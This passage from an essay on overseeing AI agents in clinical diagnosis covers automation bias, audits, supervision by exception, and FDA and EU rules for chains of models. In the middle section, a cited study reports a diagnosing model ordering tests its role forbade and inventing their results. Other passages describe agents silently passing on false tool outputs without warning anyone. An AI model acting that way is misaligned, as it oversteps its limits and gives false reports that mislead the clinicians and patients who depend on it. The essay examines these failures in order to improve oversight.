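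Reading only an agent's report isn't safe, because the report rarely mentions that the agent abandoned a correct answer. *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, an interview study, adds that an agent's supervisor may need to know what the agent has already done, what it plans to do next, and when it should stop or call for help. A recommendation alone doesn't include this information.

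The obvious remedy is to show doctors the trace. Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, with three physicians and 315 cases that included images. They compared an agent, OpenAI's o3 with tools such as image analysis and literature search, with o3 without tools. The physicians judged the agent's trace more trustworthy in 84% of cases. They ranked its final answer first in 49% of cases, against 32% for o3 without tools and 19% for the older GPT-4o.

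But the physicians were asked to rank three answers by how much they trusted them, not to find faulty tool outputs. Yan and colleagues report that physicians still ranked some of the agent's wrong answers first, and count this as over-reliance. That measure is also imperfect, because one answer had to come first even if all three were wrong. The physicians weren't told which system had written each trace, but they could easily have recognized the agent's traces by the visible tool calls.

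The study supports the claim in its title that traces raise trust, but it doesn't show whether they help doctors catch errors. If doctors trust an agent more because it shows its tool calls, a silent failure could become harder to catch. A better test would be to plant a false output in some traces and count how many doctors find it, compared with doctors who see only the report.

### Reading the case first

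One way to reduce automation bias is to have doctors record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. Software can then compare the two and detect when a doctor changes a correct diagnosis.

*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested this order with PULSE, an agent that searches the medical literature. Five junior specialists diagnosed 82 difficult hormone-related cases, then reviewed PULSE's output and diagnosed them again. Individual doctors corrected 35% to 47% of their wrong first diagnoses when PULSE disagreed with them. But they also sometimes adopted a wrong suggestion, so diagnosing first didn't fully protect them from PULSE's errors.

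Reading a case before seeing the AI's suggestion takes more time and may make good suggestions less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but had little benefit afterwards. Reading first is therefore most useful when the AI is often wrong. If the AI is nearly always right, making doctors commit first could cause more wrong diagnoses than it prevents.

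### Showing the outline and flagging disagreement

Showing an outline on the image makes large errors easy to see. In the earlier lung scan example, a doctor would probably notice at once that the agent had placed the tumour more than 20 cm from its real position. But an outline drawn a millimetre too wide still looks plausible. To catch that error, the doctor would need to see the scans from both dates side by side, along with how close the change is to the cut-off for progression.

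A visual aid doesn't guarantee that readers will scrutinize an AI finding. The simulated system in the mammography experiment could display a heatmap over the image, as RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) shows, but readers still followed its false suggestions. Dratsch proposes showing the probability of each output as well. That would have helped with RadAgent's lung nodules, which the report stated as certain even though the classifier gave them a probability of only 0.43.

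Software can also direct the doctor to places where tools disagree. The traffic light in the trial by Qazi and colleagues is the closest thing to a test of this. This method misses errors that the tools share. If two tools each err on 10% of films, and their errors are as correlated as those Wang and Li measured, about half of the first tool's errors on yes-or-no questions would go unflagged, compared with a tenth if the errors were independent.

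Doctors might also learn to dismiss flags that appear too often, as can happen with drug alerts. In *RadAgents*, more than a third of the test cases would have had a flag.

### Sampling cases for audit

As with BEACON, some faults show up only across many patients. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone outside Epic had evaluated it. When researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Sánchez uses this case to argue that clinicians can't judge a tool's calibration from individual alerts.

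An audit can find such faults by having doctors reread a random sample of cases. If 300 sampled cases contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%, because a sample that size would contain no errors only about 5% of the time if the rate were 1% ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). The auditors should read the cases without seeing the agent's answer, or the automation bias that the audit is supposed to measure will affect their readings too.

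An audit does little for the individual patient, because if a hospital samples 2% of cases, about 98% of the errors will go unreviewed. A sample large enough to estimate the overall error rate can still miss a fault that affects only a rare disease or one type of scanner.

### Every case or only the exceptions

With supervision by exception, the agent works alone and a doctor steps in only when something marks a case as doubtful. The argument for it starts from the fact that reviewers also make mistakes. Let $e$ be the AI's error rate, $c$ the share of its wrong results that the reviewer corrects, and $k$ the share of its right results that the reviewer keeps. Accuracy after review is

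$$(1 - e)k + ec$$

This is better than accepting every AI result only if

$$e > \frac{1 - k}{1 - k + c}$$

For the very experienced readers in the mammography experiment, $k$ was 0.823 and $c$ was 0.455. By this formula, they would improve on an AI only if it were wrong in more than 28% of cases, and the inexperienced readers only if it were wrong in more than 51%. These thresholds are too pessimistic for patient care, since the experiment counted a reader as wrong for picking a neighbouring BI-RADS category even if the patient's treatment would have been the same.

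However, other trials also found that AI alone did better than doctors who had its help. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors complex written cases. The doctors' median score was 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, the language model also outperformed every group of radiologists, including those who had its advice. A doctor who reviews everything may therefore overturn correct results as well as catch errors, and has less time for the doubtful cases.

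*Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary that mostly argues against autonomous AI in medicine, accepts it for simple, low-risk, high-volume tasks. Its example is ChestLink, which reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. According to the commentary, ChestLink has a sensitivity of 99.9% and handles 36.4% of normal films. If half of 10,000 films were abnormal, it would report about 1,820 normal films and 5 abnormal ones as normal. Another autonomous system, which detects diabetic eye disease, reached a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% in a trial of 900 people, without specialists checking its results.

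Both products do one narrow job whose error rates researchers can measure in advance. But when an agent chooses its own tools and answers many kinds of question, its supervisor depends on it to recognise when it needs help. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, compare this supervisor to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student turns up at the office. They argue that AI is much worse at admitting uncertainty than at solving difficult cases.

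Suppose reviewers catch 45.5% of errors when they review every case, and 60% of the errors in flagged cases because they have more time and a reason for suspicion. The system would then have to flag at least 76% of its errors for reviewers to catch as many (0.455/0.60). Flagging disagreement between the two correlated tools described above would find about half. The agents that Yang and colleagues tested outside medicine rarely warned the user when they adopted a false result. Such silent failures are the errors least likely to trigger a flag, so reviewing every case seems safer for agents of this type until someone measures what share of their errors they pass on.

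Supervision by exception could also weaken the skill it relies on. In a study of four Polish endoscopy centres, doctors working without AI found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared only the three months before with the three months after, so a change in the patients could explain some of the fall. Kantor suggests that oversight may now be at its best, since today's clinicians trained before AI was widespread and their successors may never build the same skills. Sánchez proposes that hospitals regularly test how well doctors perform unaided. The blind readings in an audit could do this at little extra cost, because they measure the doctors' accuracy as well as the agent's.

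## What medical device law asks of a chain of models

Many diagnostic tools undergo regulatory review before doctors can use them. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most of them by finding them substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. Each clearance covers a stated use, such as marking suspected pneumonia for a radiologist. If the FDA has cleared each tool in an agent separately, has anyone shown that the agent as a whole is safe?

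The break-even formula suggests that a tool's clearance can't establish the accuracy of an agent that uses it, because clearance can provide evidence about the tool's error rate but not about what a particular agent does with the tool's output. In the earlier example, the tool was wrong 20% of the time, the agent got 30% of those cases right, and its overall accuracy was 78%. With the same tool, an agent that got 60% of those cases right would have an accuracy of 84%.

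### The best parts and a worse whole

In *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025) split diagnosis into three jobs: requesting examinations and tests, labelling laboratory values as high, normal or low, and ranking the possible diagnoses. They built a system from the best available component for each job. They used the records of 2,400 emergency patients from one hospital, all with appendicitis, pancreatitis, an inflamed gallbladder or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel).

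Eight language models first each did all three jobs on 1,190 cases. The researchers picked GPT-4o for requesting tests, GPT-4.1 for laboratory values and Gemini 2.0 Flash for diagnosis. They then tested this combination, 25 other combinations and the eight single models on another 1,190 cases.

| | Best components | Most accurate combination |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 67.7% | 77.4% |
| Stopped requesting tests too early | 84 cases | 23 cases |
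| Diagnosing model tried to order tests itself | 165 cases | 9 cases |
| Invented test results | 165 cases | 5 cases |

The gap of almost ten points is somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the most accurate combination after seeing the test results. Even so, the system with the best components was more accurate than only two of the other 25 combinations and one of the eight single models.

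GPT-4o sometimes stopped before requesting an essential test, often a scan for a patient with pancreatitis. Gemini then tried to order tests, which its role didn't allow, and made up the results. The most accurate combination swapped the two models' roles, so that Gemini requested tests and GPT-4o made the diagnosis.

Bedi and colleagues suspect that models from different families pass information to each other badly. Combinations of three different models had a lower median accuracy, but there were only six such combinations, and the difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests.

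How the researchers chose the components may also explain much of the result. They scored each model's requests by dividing its coverage of the recommended types of test by the number of tests it ordered, so ordering fewer tests for the same coverage raised the score. Across all the systems, this score had almost no correlation with diagnostic accuracy (−0.06). A cleared tool could have the same problem. A classifier tuned to miss very few pneumonias might suit a radiologist who checks every alert, but not an agent that treats every alert as a diagnosis.

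The study shows that a system can perform poorly even when its components score well, and Bedi and colleagues want regulators to require evidence from the whole system. The components were older language models, not cleared devices, so the study can't show how often cleared tools perform poorly when combined.

### When software counts as a device in the United States

In 2016 Congress excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The exclusion has four conditions, and the first is that the software must not be intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image. The decision support step of FDA's *Digital Health Policy Navigator*, an online questionnaire for developers, starts with a question about this condition. A pneumonia classifier that analyses medical images fails it, however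 simple the model is.

Roughly, the second condition is that the software works with medical information, and the third is that it supports a health professional's decision. The fourth is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so doesn't have to rely primarily on the recommendation itself. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports complaints that the FDA's 2022 reading of these conditions went beyond the law.

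The FDA replaced that reading in January 2026. The Digital Medicine Society reports that, under the new guidance, the agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other conditions. Software for urgent decisions usually remains a device because its user has no time to check the recommendation. The change therefore makes little difference to an agent that reads X-rays. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the guidance doesn't specifically mention artificial intelligence, let alone agents.

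A product can contain both device functions and other functions. By law, the FDA cannot regulate the other functions as devices, but when it reviews a device function, it may consider how the other functions affect that device function. For example, if a company sells a pneumonia classifier with a program that drafts letters, the FDA could examine whether the program distorts the classifier's result.

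A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan for planned updates. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI software in 2024, according to Xtalks' *Agentic AI Comes to the FDA* (2025).

An update that does not reduce a tool's accuracy can still cause errors in an agent that uses the tool. Suppose a classifier labels a film "pneumonia" at scores of 0.60 or more. An update lowers all the scores and moves the cut-off to 0.45, so every film keeps its label. An agent that reads the raw scores and still applies 0.60 will now miss pneumonia in a patient whose film scores 0.50.

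### Questions about agents, but no guidance yet

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which includes questions about agents. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no policy change. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA proposes no separate framework for agents and that formal policy could be months or years away.

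The FDA's discussion paper favours testing the whole product. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, quotes it as making the target of evaluation "the final user-facing device, as configured and intended to be deployed". One of the FDA paper's ten suggested areas of testing covers agents, including whether they recognise tool errors. Passing such a test would show that an agent can recognise the errors included in it, which clearance of the agent's tools cannot show.

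The FDA also suggests judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an output can direct the doctor more strongly as it becomes more specific and personal, even if it avoids words such as "recommend". A chain can therefore be riskier than its parts, because a language model can turn a classifier's score of 0.62, which is only information, into a diagnosis of pneumonia and an instruction to start antibiotics.

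The most disputed idea is to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics argues that a study before launch tests only one version of the software, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells services to companies that would save money under this arrangement, but its point about versions is fair. Monitoring would have to include independent checks of the diagnosis, because silent failures don't appear in a count of software errors. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, adds that the FDA has suggested this trade before for other devices but has been reluctant to make it.

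Updates are harder to manage when another company runs the language model, because that company may change the model without asking the device's manufacturer. The FDA asks how manufacturers should detect such changes (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). One option is to repeat the original tests after every change. Another is for the model's developer to voluntarily give the FDA a file of confidential information, including commitments about updates. The agency had more than 500 comments by early November, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

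### What the European Union will require, and when

In the European Union, AI in medical devices comes under both the Medical Device Regulation, which already applies, and the AI Act. The AI Act treats a device as high-risk if it contains AI and needs an assessment by an outside body, which most diagnostic software does. Three of its duties matter most for a chain of models:

- Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, so that people can trace risks and monitor the system in use. For medical systems it sets out the purposes of the log but not the entries, so it is unclear whether a log without each tool's raw output would be enough.

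- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it.

- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise when it interacts with other systems.

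Article 15 comes closest to addressing error propagation. It applies to the AI system as a whole, so a provider couldn't satisfy it just by listing the accuracy of each tool. Fault injection, in which testers make tools return false results, would be a natural way to show resilience, but the article doesn't prescribe it.

Under the Medical Device Regulation, if a manufacturer intends a device for use with other devices or equipment, the whole combination must be safe. The two laws apply in parallel, but a manufacturer can combine much of the paperwork and have one outside body assess compliance with both.

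None of the three AI Act duties applies to medical devices yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The date for medical devices is now 2 August 2028, as a table by FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, shows. Before the change it was 2 August 2027. (MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, gives the old date as 2 August 2026, but that was the date for standalone high-risk systems such as credit scoring, which now have until 2 December 2027.)

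The medical device industry had wanted the AI requirements to apply only through device law. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that lawmakers agreed to exempt industrial AI but not medical devices.

### A cleared classifier and a general language model

Suppose a hospital connects a cleared pneumonia classifier to a general language model that writes the conclusion. The manufacturer designed the classifier for radiologists, who see its score next to the film, but the language model receives only the score. For one patient the classifier returns 0.62, and the language model writes "Pneumonia in the right lower lobe." The language model made up the location, so testing the classifier alone could not have revealed the error.

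In the United States, the manufacturer is responsible for the classifier when it is used as the FDA cleared it. The language model's developer doesn't become a device manufacturer merely because a hospital uses its model, since the FDA regulates medical functions rather than models. Under the approach in the discussion paper, the company that makes the finished device must show that the device is safe. In this case nobody sells a finished device, but the hospital chose the parts, connected them and wrote the instructions, so it is the obvious candidate to be responsible for the combination.

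It is unclear whether writing the conclusion is a device function. If the language model also received the film, it would be analysing a medical image and would fail the first condition for exclusion. If it receives only a score, the hospital's argument that it handles text still seems weak, because the system as a whole turns a film into a diagnosis and a doctor who sees only the sentence can't review the basis for it. It is also unclear how the FDA would treat a hospital that builds such software only for its own patients.

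In December 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, a product that contains a language model. Innolitics describes it as a conversational system with a fixed protocol inside. The hospital's system has no such protocol to limit what the language model writes.

In the European Union, a company that sold the same combination for diagnosis would have to get the whole product assessed. A hospital may not need the usual certification if it makes the device for its own patients. The Medical Device Regulation allows this when no equivalent product on the market meets those patients' needs and the device satisfies the relevant safety requirements.

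Under the AI Act, anyone who gives a general model a new purpose that makes it high-risk takes on a provider's duties. But a device counts as high-risk only if it needs an outside assessment, and a device made under the hospital exemption doesn't need one. A hospital's combination of models might therefore be exempt from Articles 12, 14 and 15 even after August 2028, although nobody outside the hospital has tested it.

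Professional bodies have started to fill the gap. Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* summarises a non-binding framework from October 2026 that assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. By this standard, the hospital would carry much of the responsibility. The manufacturer may not know that a language model receives the classifier's scores.

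### Harm that incident reports could miss

None of the experiments described so far traced harm to a patient back to a chain of models. But most of them used old cases, benchmarks or simulated records, so they couldn't have detected such harm. Incident reports could miss it too.

American hospitals must report a death or serious injury when they learn that a device may have caused or contributed to it. Suppose the classifier gives a patient with pneumonia a score of 0.35, the language model writes "no pneumonia", and a busy radiologist signs the report. The patient returns three days later with sepsis. The hospital would probably record this as the radiologist's missed diagnosis, because the radiologist signed the report and the software produced no error message.

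Anyone who suspected the software would have to decide which device to name. The classifier may have worked as specified, since even a tool with 90% sensitivity misses one pneumonia in ten. The language model may not be registered as a device. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) makes the related point that errors are hard to attribute when a product is built on another company's model. The model may also have changed since the patient's scan, in which case investigators couldn't reproduce the error.

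If two hospitals used the same faulty language model with different classifiers, each might report a problem with its own classifier, and no one might connect the two reports. The common cause would be much easier to find if each report listed every model in the chain, with its version.
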